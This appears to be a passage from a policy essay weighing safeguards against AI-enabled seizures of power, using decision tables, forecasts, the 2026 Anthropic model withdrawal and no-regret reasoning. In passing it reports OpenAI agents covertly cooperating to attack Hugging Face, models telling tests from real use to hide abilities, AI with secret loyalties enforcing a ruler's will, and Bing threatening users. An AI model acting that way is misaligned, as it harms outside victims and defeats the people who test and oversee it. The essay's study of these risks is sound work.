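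The largest recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, collected forecasts about democracies in general between May 19 and June 10, 2026. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected roughly no change. If all eight countries had the same independent risk, a 25% chance of losing two or more would imply about 12% for each. That is close to Davidson's figure, but partly by luck, because the survey counted backsliding of every kind and countries that face the same technology at the same time don't have independent risks.

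Forecasting sites give a wider spread. In October 2025, *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* reported that Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the United States would no longer be a democracy by 2030, and a 3% chance that Donald Trump would hold power beyond 2028. The gap comes mostly from what each question counts as the end of democracy. Real-money markets also overprice distant, unlikely events, because few people bother to bet against them for a small return. If an event is priced at 5%, someone betting against it stakes 95 cents to win 5, which over four years earns about 1.3% a year if the event doesn't happen.

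Ten per cent is a reasonable working figure, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three. At that probability, the heavy package is the better choice in the running example, provided no other considerations affect the decision.

### How long a ruler with AI might last

Most dictatorships have ended within a generation. Barbara Geddes's *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999) compares authoritarian regimes since the Second World War. Military regimes lasted about nine years on average, personal dictatorships about 15 and single-party regimes about 23. Slides toward autocracy also tend to reverse. The *Prediction markets* post cites research by V-Dem, a project that scores countries on democracy, in which 73% of such episodes since the mid-1990s reversed.

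These averages allow a rough dollar estimate of L, the loss from a successful power grab. Daron Acemoglu and three other economists estimated in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019) that becoming a democracy raises a country's output per person by about 20% over 25 years. If losing democracy lowers output by as much as gaining it raises output, and the loss builds up steadily, fifteen years of personal rule would cost nine-tenths of one year's national output. If that loss is the 1,000 in the running example, the light package's cost of 1 is about $27 billion in an economy the size of America's, and the heavy package's cost of 20 is about $540 billion. Those are generous budgets, and a real package that cost less would look better than the one in the example. The estimate of L is also low because it leaves out imprisonment, killing and the loss of any say in government.

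On the same assumptions, a century of such rule would cost about 17.5 years of output, 19 times the previous estimate. The probability above which the heavy package beats waiting would fall from 2.5% to about 0.13%.

AI could keep a ruler in place that long, partly by replacing the people who might refuse orders. 80,000 Hours argues that succession would also matter less, because AI systems could go on enforcing a dead ruler's wishes. And if one regime came to dominate the world, no foreign power could remove it.

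AI might also make such a ruler worse at ruling. In the July 2025 interview, Davidson agreed that the most extreme kind of loyal AI would endorse whatever the dictator had last said, even against the dictator's own interests. A regime that takes such advice could make mistakes that lose it power, though an automated army might help it survive them.

Some people also expect a secure dictator to do less harm each year. Astral Codex Ten argues that a ruler in no danger, in a world of abundance, would have no reason to be brutal except sadism, which is uncommon. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this argument compelling, because spite and fanaticism would remain and seizing power attracts people with bad traits.

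The historical averages are data, but they come from regimes that needed soldiers and officials. Everything about regimes that don't need them is argument.

### Safeguards that give someone power

Besides costing money and causing delay, safeguards could give someone the kind of power they were meant to prevent. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power, as 80,000 Hours points out, but may make it easier for officials to do so. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it, even if it was created with good intentions.

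Rules can concentrate markets as well. After the GDPR took effect, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15% for European visitors, according to a study by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%. Requiring a licence to train frontier models could also concentrate AI development. With fewer developers, one would be more likely to get far ahead of the rest, which is one of the conditions for a power grab.

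Large companies may also capture their regulators. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* that foreign policy experts listed regulatory capture among their top concerns, and that 75% expected non-state actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. Only 5% expected regulators, courts and other domestic institutions to keep up with AI. These are opinions, but they raise doubts about heavy packages, which depend on those institutions.

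Putting all frontier development into one government project is the extreme case, but a single developer would have no competitor to race and could keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. Davidson thinks a carefully designed project might even lower the risk of a coup, because so little constrains companies or presidents now. He still prefers several competing projects under regulation.

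### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US order on June 12, 2026 came close to testing these worries. The Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest and most powerful models. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everybody. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains the likely legal route, which is that export control law lets the department impose a licence requirement by letter, without public rulemaking. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

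David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models. It was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was a safety measure, a punishment or both.

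Ten days earlier, the president's executive order had expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing regime without a law behind it. The think tank opposes the administration but concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

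Its stronger point is that such a power would let an administration secretly decide that the Republican National Committee is a "trusted partner" entitled to early access to a new model before an election and that the Democratic National Committee isn't. The administration could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. Nobody has shown that either has happened. But the administration finalised its framework for reviewing models in early August without publishing it, and in September the advocacy group Protect Democracy went to court to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). As of October, outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had access to it (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

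The immediate disruption was modest. Anthropic's models were back within 19 days of the order, by July 1, and OpenAI's broad launch was delayed about 12 days. The more lasting change is that companies now know what may follow if they refuse a request.

Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block models that independent assessors found too dangerous, with protections against favouritism. The government then used such a power without those protections. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thought that Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls but that the order was still a serious escalation in the politicisation of AI. Advocates of strong safeguards can't assume that the government will adopt the version they propose.

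### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued against powers of this kind a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because institutions adopt new tools slowly even when invention is fast. They think it is a mistake to try to keep powerful AI in few hands through policies such as licensing and limits on freely downloadable models. They argue that such policies become harder to enforce as the cost of building a given capability falls, concentrate the technology in a few companies, and leave society with little other protection once the restrictions fail.

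Narayanan and Kapoor instead recommend resilience, which means building many overlapping defences so that no single failure is decisive. Examples include a free press, reporting of AI incidents and AI tools for the people who defend computer networks. Their argument fits power grabs well because a would-be ruler can capture one licensing office much more easily than courts, newspapers, state governments and a dozen AI developers.

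Their forecast has held up less well than their advice. They expected adoption in high-stakes work to keep trailing invention by decades, and pointed to fields such as criminal justice and medicine, where institutions still relied mostly on simple statistical models. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis had missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the group behind the fast-moving *AI 2027* scenario, argues that the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals were still deliberating when one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT in clinical decisions. The group expected AI companies, politicians' offices and the military to matter most. The Defense Department's rapid adoption of AI supports that view, and the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos led to an executive order within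 two months. Narayanan and Kapoor can still point out that using a tool is different from giving it authority. The two camps have since published a joint article on what they agree about.

Speed is the bigger difficulty for resilience. Courts, journalists and voters work over months and years, and if Davidson is right, the danger could arise and pass between two elections. Spreading AI among several companies also doesn't help much if each has a chief executive whom nobody can overrule. Davidson's proposals combine resilience with some restriction. Separate companies would keep building separate systems, which could audit each other for secret loyalties, and rules would require each company to be open about its own systems. No single office would have to control all the models.

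### Adding a third state

The running example's table has no column for this danger. Suppose we add a third case in which nobody would otherwise attempt a power grab, but an official abuses any strong new powers that exist. The heavy package creates such powers, and its loss in this case is 500, half that of a full seizure. The loss is 0 from waiting and the usual 1 from the light package. All these numbers are judgments, as are the probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%.

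| | No threat (90%) | Threat is real (5%) | Strong powers abused (5%) | Average loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 780 |
| Light package | 1 | 601 | 1 | 31 | 381 |
| Heavy package | 20 | 220 | 500 | 54 | 500 |

The heavy package is now slightly worse on average than doing nothing. Its largest regret has risen from 20 to 500, so minimax regret now favours the light package instead. Only maximin still favours the heavy package, whose worst loss is 500, compared with 601 for the light package.

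Even a small chance of abuse can change the ranking. With the probability of the threat held at 5%, the heavy package loses its lead over the light one once the chance of abuse passes about 0.2%, and becomes worse than waiting at about 4.2%. At Davidson's 10%, the heavy package keeps its lead until the chance of abuse reaches about 4.4%.

The table still assumes that the person who might seize power and the person who might abuse the safeguards are different people. In the head-of-government route they may be the same. Suppose half of the threat comes from companies, against which the heavy package works as assumed, and half from a president who would control the package and against whom it would have no effect. The heavy package then averts 40% of the loss instead of 80%, and its total when the threat is real rises to 620. The light package's total is still 601 if it works equally well against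 both. The heavy package would then be worse than the light one in all three states, whatever their probabilities.

Zero is too low a figure for waiting, however. The June order relied on export powers that already existed, so a government that adopts no safeguards still has tools it can abuse. If abuse of those older powers would cause a loss of 300 under either waiting or the light package, the average losses become 65 for waiting, 46 for the light package and 54 for the heavy one. The heavy package is then better than waiting again, but not better than the light package.

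How the heavy package is drafted could matter as much as the probabilities in the table. At those probabilities, it beats the light package only if the loss from abuse falls from 500 to below 40. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to attach public disclosure, court review and a possible congressional override to any power to restrict a model. Those conditions would have to prevent more than nine-tenths of the loss from abuse for the heavy package to come out ahead.

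## When waiting for more evidence pays

A government that worries officials might abuse the powers the heavy package creates could wait and adopt it later if evidence of a real threat appears. Whether waiting is better than acting now depends mostly on how likely that evidence is to arrive in time.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be better to delay an irreversible decision, such as whether to develop wild land. Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 100, and leaving the valley alone will turn out to be worth either 0 or 180, with equal odds. Someone who has to decide today should build, because 100 is more than the average of 90. Someone who can wait to learn the valley's value will build if it is 0 and preserve the valley if it is 180, which averages 140. The extra 40 is the option value, the value of keeping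 a choice open until one knows more. Waiting is better as long as the losses from delay are less than 40, even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

With power grabs, acting too early and acting too late are both hard to undo. Early safeguards keep a society's options open, but so does holding off on a rule or an agency that would be difficult to abolish. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, which Winter and Bullock (2026) cite in *Radical Optionality* to argue against a sweeping ban on state AI laws, since Congress would be unlikely to reverse it. The low number is an equally good reason not to delay, because a safeguard that Congress hasn't passed by the time the country needs it will probably stay missing.

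### Acting now or on a warning

The threshold formula, which says that a package is worth its cost when p exceeds C/(eL), compares acting now with never acting. To allow for acting later, let a be the chance that, if the threat is real, a clear warning arrives early enough for the government to put the package in place. A government that waits then pays for the package only after a warning, and suffers the whole loss if no warning comes. Its average loss is

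p[a(C + (1 − e)L) + (1 − a)L]

Acting now costs C + p(1 − e)L on average. That is the smaller of the two when

p(1 − a)eL > C(1 − pa)

The left side is the loss the package averts when no warning would have come. The right side is the package's cost, reduced by the chance that the government would have incurred it anyway. If warnings never come (a = 0), the rule is the same as the threshold formula. If they always come (a = 1), the left side is zero and the government should always wait.

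In the running example, p is 5%. If a is 90%, the heavy package has 4 on the left side and 19.1 on the right, so the government should wait. The light package has 2 on the left and 0.96 on the right, so the government should adopt it now. If a is 50%, the heavy package just passes, with 20 on the left and 19.5 on the right. Waiting is better when a is above about 51% for the heavy package and about 95% for the light one.

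So far, the choice has been between adopting a package now and adopting it later. A government can also adopt the light package now and add the heavy one, at its full cost of 20, after a warning.

| Average loss at a 5% threat, if the chance of a timely warning is | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then adopt the heavy package on a warning | 46.1 | 30.5 | 14.9 |
| Adopt the heavy package now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
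| Adopt the light package now, add the heavy one on a warning | 29.1 | 21.5 | 13.9 |

The mixed plan has the smallest loss in every column. At a 5% threat, adopting the heavy package now beats it only if the chance of a timely warning is below about 5%. The heavy package's narrow pass at a = 0.5 therefore means much less than it seems to, because the comparison there is with doing nothing in the meantime. A larger threat changes the result. At the 10% that Tom Davidson of Forethought guessed for the United States, adopting the heavy package now is better unless the chance of a timely warning is above about 55%.

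The table leaves out false alarms. If false warnings came in one in ten cases where there was no threat, they would add 1.9 to the average loss of either plan that waits. The table also leaves out abuse of the heavy package's powers. This makes acting now look better than it should, because a government that holds the package back risks that abuse only after a warning.

### How likely a timely warning is

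A warning is useful only if something visible happens, somebody with authority recognises what it means, and the safeguards are working before the attempt. If the chances of these were 80%, 70% and 50%, each given the ones before it, the chance of a useful warning would be 28%. For that to reach 90%, each of the three would have to be about 97%. The 80%, 70% and 50% are guesses to illustrate how the chances combine.

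The speed of AI progress affects all of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, stopped collecting evidence in December 2025, when coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. As of December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Officials who judge the danger by last year's systems will act late. Winter and Bullock observe that institutions generally handle steep trends badly. The International Energy Agency, for example, repeatedly forecast that growth in solar power would level off while the industry kept growing at roughly 25% a year.

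Testing may not give much warning either. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Secrecy makes visible signs rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from an internal environment that was supposed to be secure. In August, *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new details of how the agents had worked together beforehand. The disclosure was fairly quick, but the attack had a victim outside OpenAI. An executive who gave an internal model private instructions, or an official who misused a model on a classified network, would leave no such victim to complain.

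Winter and Bullock think it then takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers. Europe's experience fits that. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, but EU protection for people who report breaches of it was due to start only in August 2026.

Governments can move faster when they already have the power to act, as with the June order to Anthropic, but the company complied with that order. I expect a plotter in high office, or one with a stronger model than the government's, to be harder to stop on short notice.

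My guess is that a is below one half for a plot inside a company or a classified programme. It is probably higher for gradual backsliding, which happens in public, though it is hard to get people to agree on what they are seeing.

### Whether slow adoption teaches more

If evidence is worth waiting for, a government also has to decide how fast to let AI spread while it waits. Two economic models of this problem imply opposite policies.

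Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may or may not bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched can't switch back. The longer nothing bad happens, the less likely a disaster seems. If the initial probability is μ and a disaster, where there is going to be one, arrives at a rate of λ a year, then after t quiet years the probability is

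μe^(−λt) / (μe^(−λt) + 1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability that the technology will lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of 5% a year, for an average wait of 20 years. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch to the technology once its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, so sectors switch in order of risk, starting with the lowest. In their example, where half the sectors can't switch back and the damage is one to five times a sector's output, full adoption takes about 40 years.

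In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the faster a new technology grows, the more slowly society should adopt it. If the technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption on the best path takes almost 60 years. More capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay gives up relatively little when the future is so much richer. Private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the technology's use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small.

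In their model, learning depends only on time, so society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They justify this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls that assumption "lab learning" and replaces it. In Gans's two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out during the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so with no adoption the regulator learns nothing, however long it waits.

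In a numerical example with two periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, harmful AI causes damage of 4, and payoffs in the second period are weighted at 0.9 of those in the first. A regulator who ignores learning adopts only if the probability of harm, μ, is below 25%. A regulator who accounts for learning, and can reverse course, can adopt fully in the first period and continue only if no harm appears. The expected payoff is then 1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ), which is positive as long as μ is below about 39%. In this example, a regulator who puts μ between 25% and about 39% should therefore adopt AI at once to learn whether it is harmful.

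If nobody can reverse adoption, the advice becomes more cautious again. At a 25% probability of harm, the expected payoff from adopting in a share x of the economy is 0.675 × x(1 − x), which is greatest when x is one half. More adoption reveals more about whether the technology is harmful, but leaves more of the economy unable to abandon it if it is.

The disagreement is about where evidence of harm can be found. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives misinformation and disruption to schools as examples of harms that are hard to assess without real use. Acemoglu and Lensman concede at the end of their paper that society might learn something from early adoption, and they suggest experiments in a few sectors.

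I think each side is right about part of the evidence on power grabs. Auditors can search a model for a hidden loyalty, or test whether it obeys an unlawful order, without any government department relying on it. But we can only learn how officials behave when AI does their subordinates' work, and whether anyone notices an abuse, once the AI is in use.

A bigger problem with applying either model to power grabs is that, in both, the regulator survives the disaster and can still change policy. After a successful seizure of power, the regulator may not be able to, and the signal that Gans's regulator is waiting for could be the seizure itself. Gans's case for speed therefore applies to abuses that a state survives, such as a police force using AI to harass critics. That favours adopting AI first in ordinary offices whose mistakes others can see and correct, and last in military command and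 internal security. Acemoglu and Lensman's model implies the same order.

### The evidence dilemma and rules that produce evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly and evidence about its effects comes slowly, so policymakers who act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A United Nations scientific panel repeated the idea in July 2026, warning that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). In the formula's terms, the panel thinks a is low.

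The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, urged governments to act now in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026. The speech was about AI agents that nobody controls, not about people who use obedient ones to take power. The safety report has no chapter on such power grabs either, although Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought are among its writers. We shouldn't expect evidence on power grabs to accumulate without deliberate effort.

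One option is to adopt rules designed to produce evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue for such rules in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, responding to people who want proof of harm before any regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on empirical evidence. Seventeen academics, in a joint article, wanted a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

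Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can measure and give too little attention to events that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the one that killed its crew, and that record made its engineers less attentive to warnings. Companies that face regulation also fund much of the research. Tobacco and fossil fuel firms used calls for more proof to delay rules for years.

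The tobacco comparison only partly fits, because smoking was already harming people while the industry cast doubt on the evidence. Nobody has yet carried out an AI-enabled power grab, so people can sincerely doubt the risk. The Challenger comparison is closer, because the absence of past disasters is weak evidence that a rare one won't happen.

The central distinction in *Pitfalls* is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. On this reading, they are closer to the seventeen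 academics than the argument between them suggests, since few process rules are highly committal.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists fifteen regulatory goals for producing evidence about AI risks, including registration of the most capable models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine and the United States one. The paper most emphasizes documents that courts and the public can examine. Lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers because plaintiffs could later use the documents against them, so without a legal duty to keep such records, much of the evidence would never exist.

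They answer the complaint that this is too burdensome by saying that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. They answer the fear that disclosure will lead to heavier rules by saying that this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which is a proper use of evidence.

The running example gives a rough value for such rules. Under the mixed plan, at a 5% threat, each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of a timely warning cuts the average loss by 1.9. So a reporting rule that costs as much as the whole light package is worth having if it raises that chance by more than about five points, even if it prevents nothing directly.

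Nearly everything on the list concerns what developers must document and disclose. Those requirements would help reveal a power grab plotted inside an AI company, but nothing on the list obliges a government to disclose how its own offices use AI. The reports may even help a would-be autocrat who controls the agency that receives them.

### Building the capacity to regulate first

Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, turn the idea into a general strategy. They would have governments avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare intensively to regulate well later. Their reasoning starts from four assumptions:

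- AI could bring a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
- Nobody knows what form it will take.
- A technology with such military uses will need some government oversight.
- The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

The word "radical" refers to the effort they would put into preparation. They would spend almost any amount of money and political capital on it, while opposing rules that slow innovation.

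The measures include duties to report to government and publish safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and faster hiring at better pay. They also include rules that regulators can update. California's vetoed bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million.

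They claim that all this would impose "only negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their example for reporting is a good one, a rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned. About five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department every few months, and none objected to the principle. But the burden would have been light because the companies were already running the tests whose results they would have sent. A duty to search each new model for secret loyalties would be much more burdensome because it would require new research.

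Winter and Bullock also concede some costs. Publishing too much could expose trade secrets, audits are more burdensome than reports, and whistleblower laws would bring some frivolous lawsuits. Their security standards would be voluntary, but they suggest making compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts, which would leave companies that depend on those contracts little choice. These costs are more fairly described as "small" than "negligible", and they will stay small only if the measures are drafted well.

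The claim about money holds up better. Suppose preparation raises the chance that safeguards are ready in time from 50% to 90%, with the other two guesses unchanged. The chance of a timely warning then rises from 28% to about 50%. At a 5% threat, that increase is worth about 4.3 units, or some $115 billion at the earlier estimate of $27 billion a unit. Winter and Bullock argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would repay its cost a thousand times over. If preparation had only a 5% chance of producing that improvement, it would still be worth about $6 billion. The risk of power grabs alone would justify a very well-funded testing office, though not unlimited spending.

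Critics of the strategy worry that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock admit that they can't rule this out. They reply that their proposal is mostly for information and staff, and that elected branches can supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) adds that AI companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demanded action. A related objection is that rules agencies can quickly rewrite are less democratic than statutes. The reply is that an unprepared government is more likely to end up with something much less democratic, such as a secret state project to build advanced AI.

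Critics of relying on private standards alone argue that even the leading proposals for private regulators depend on a capable public office to license them, and that no industry body can compel an uncooperative company.

The objection most relevant to power grabs is that a government could use its new capacity to entrench itself. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, and they suggest that officials should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. They also argue that some capacities, such as an office that is good at testing models for dangerous behaviour, protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them.

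That is persuasive for testing, but their reply about supervision is weaker. In the United States they rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House is itself the threat in one of the main routes to a power grab. A reader commenting on Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of June 29, 2026, under which the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. An expert regulator is a much weaker check if the president can dismiss its leaders.

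Somebody also has to decide when the time for preparation is over. If the official who makes that decision is the one under suspicion, the warning will not lead to action. Winter and Bullock list one measure that could help, a rule that legislators write in advance and that takes effect only when a stated condition occurs. It would save the months it takes to pass a law. For a threat from inside the government, legislators would also need to let a court, not the executive, decide whether the condition has occurred.

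## What makes a safeguard worthwhile whether or not the threat is real

The case for acting early has so far depended on guesses about how likely a power grab is and how likely a warning is to arrive in time. Some measures might be justified without either guess, because they would be worth having even if nobody ever tried to seize power. Climate policymakers call such measures "no-regret" and have more than thirty years of experience with how they turn out.

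### Where the term comes from

In a speech in January 1989, James Baker, the new American secretary of state, proposed responding to global warming with steps that would also have other benefits. All Our Yesterdays' *Jan 30, 1989*, a post on a climate history blog, describes the speech as an attempt to keep everyone more or less in agreement. People who wanted much more action liked the argument too. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* quotes the Democratic senator Timothy Wirth, who said that saving energy would mean "doing the right thing anyway" even if the theory of global warming was wrong.

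The first Bush administration made the idea its official position, and Gray and Rivkin (1991) explained it to readers of *Foreign Policy* in *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy*. Many measures seemed to be free. In 1991 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the United States could cut or offset 10% to 40% of its emissions at low cost or a net saving. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, estimated in *Climate Change 1995* that most countries could cut 10% to 30% of theirs at no cost or a net saving.

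The administration used no-regret measures partly as a reason to avoid anything stronger. It refused a binding target in the 1992 climate treaty and relied mostly on voluntary programmes, such as one that encouraged companies to install efficient lighting. The United States missed the treaty's non-binding aim, which was for rich countries to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000.

### A side benefit in the running example

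Climate economists call a measure no-regret if its other benefits, such as lower energy bills and cleaner air, at least equal its cost to society, without counting the benefit to the climate. A no-regret measure against power grabs leaves society better off than doing nothing in every scenario considered, including the one with no threat. A low-regret measure has a small net cost if there is no threat and a large benefit if there is one.

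In the running example, the light package costs 1 and averts 40% of a loss of 1,000. Suppose it also has a side benefit of 2 whether or not the threat is real, because better records and second signatures reduce fraud and improve security. Its total loss is then 2 lower in either case. If the threat is not real, the total loss falls from 1 to −1, which is a net gain of 1.

| Total loss | No threat | Threat is real | Strong powers abused | Largest regret |
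|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 780 |
| Light package with side benefit | −1 | 599 | −1 | 379 |
| Heavy package | 20 | 220 | 500 | 501 |

The light package now beats waiting in all three states, so it beats waiting whatever their probabilities. The threshold formula gives the same result. With a side benefit B, a package is worth its cost when

p > (C − B) / (eL)

C − B is −1, so the threshold is below zero and the package is worth adopting even if the threat probability is zero. Someone who thinks AI-enabled coups are science fiction and someone who expects one within five years should both adopt it.

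Calling a safeguard "no-regret" means only that nobody will later wish they had done nothing instead. The light package still has a largest regret of 379, because a government that adopted only that package would wish it had adopted the heavy one if the threat turned out to be real.

### Four tests

A safeguard against power grabs deserves the label if it passes four tests:

- It pays for itself without the threat. Its ordinary benefits at least cover its cost, including the time of everyone who has to comply.
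- It works if the threat is real. It hinders a person who knows about it, has authority and is trying to get around it.
- It gives nobody new power that they could abuse.
- Legislators can correct it if they designed it badly.

Failing the payment test matters least. If a package's side benefit is slightly smaller than its cost, the threat probability needed to justify it is slightly above zero, and almost anyone would agree that the threat is at least that likely.

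Failing the effectiveness test is worse. Suppose the package has a net cost of one third of a unit. If it averts 40% of the loss, it breaks even at a threat probability of one in 1,200. If plotters can evade it so easily that it averts only 0.1% of the loss, it breaks even at 33%. An ineffective measure with a large side benefit would still be worth adopting, but only as an ordinary administrative reform, and it might make people feel safer than they are.

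The test about new power rules out the heavy package and is hard for light packages to pass too. The light package's net gain in ordinary times is only 1, so if someone could use it to do more than 1 unit of damage, waiting would be better in the state where that happened, and the decision would again depend on probabilities.

Being able to correct a safeguard matters because its cost is only an estimate, and a wasteful rule keeps costing money until someone repeals it. If a rule can be undone, a mistake does little lasting harm, so there is much less reason to wait for better evidence. But a rule that one leader can cancel will not restrain that leader, so the power to correct it has to belong to a legislature or a court.

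### If a measure is free, why has nobody adopted it?

An economist will be suspicious of a claim that a safeguard saves money, because if it did, sensible organisations should already be using it.

Energy economists have argued about the same puzzle for decades. In 2009 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that the United States could invest $520 billion in energy efficiency and save $1.2 trillion. If so, households and companies were passing up an enormous profit. Hunt Allcott and Michael Greenstone reviewed the evidence in *Is There an Energy Efficiency Gap?* (2012). People may miss good investments because they don't know about the savings, or because a landlord would have to pay for insulation that lowers a tenant's bills. Or the investments may be worse than they look, because engineers' estimates overstate the savings and leave out the trouble of having the work done. Allcott and Greenstone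 found some evidence that people do miss good investments, but the losses were far smaller than the engineers' figures implied.

Greenstone later tested one programme with Meredith Fowlie and Catherine Wolfram. *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018) covers about 30,000 Michigan households that were probably eligible for free insulation and similar work under a federal programme for low-income people. The researchers encouraged a random selection of these households to apply. The work cost about twice the value of the energy it saved, and the programme's models had predicted more than three times the actual savings. Even counting the benefit of lower emissions, the average return was about −7.8% a year. Less than 1% of the households that received no encouragement took part, and an intensive campaign raised that only to about 6% among the others, which suggests that the paperwork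 and disruption were a real burden.

Claims that logging or a second signature will cover its own cost may therefore be too optimistic. If the side benefit of 2 is a forecast, and forecasts of safeguards' benefits are as inflated as the Michigan ones, the true figure is about 0.67. The light package then has a net cost of a third of a unit and is a low-regret measure. The decision hardly changes, because the package needs a threat probability of only one in 1,200 to be worthwhile, but its supporters can no longer tell a complete sceptic that it has no net cost.

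Safeguards against power grabs can also go unadopted for a reason that doesn't apply to home insulation, which is that the people who would have to adopt them are often the people they would constrain. A record of who used an AI system, and for what, benefits taxpayers, courts and opposition parties, but the head of the agency has to answer the awkward questions it raises. The nearest case in energy is the landlord who won't pay to cut a tenant's bills, but that landlord is only indifferent, whereas an official who wants to use AI against opponents has a reason to fight the record. Even an honest official may dislike being watched.

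Even a nearly free measure can be dropped. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule for AI developers, and the next administration abandoned it although none of the companies had objected to the principle. This is weak evidence that anyone was protecting themselves, because administrations abandon their predecessors' rules for many reasons.

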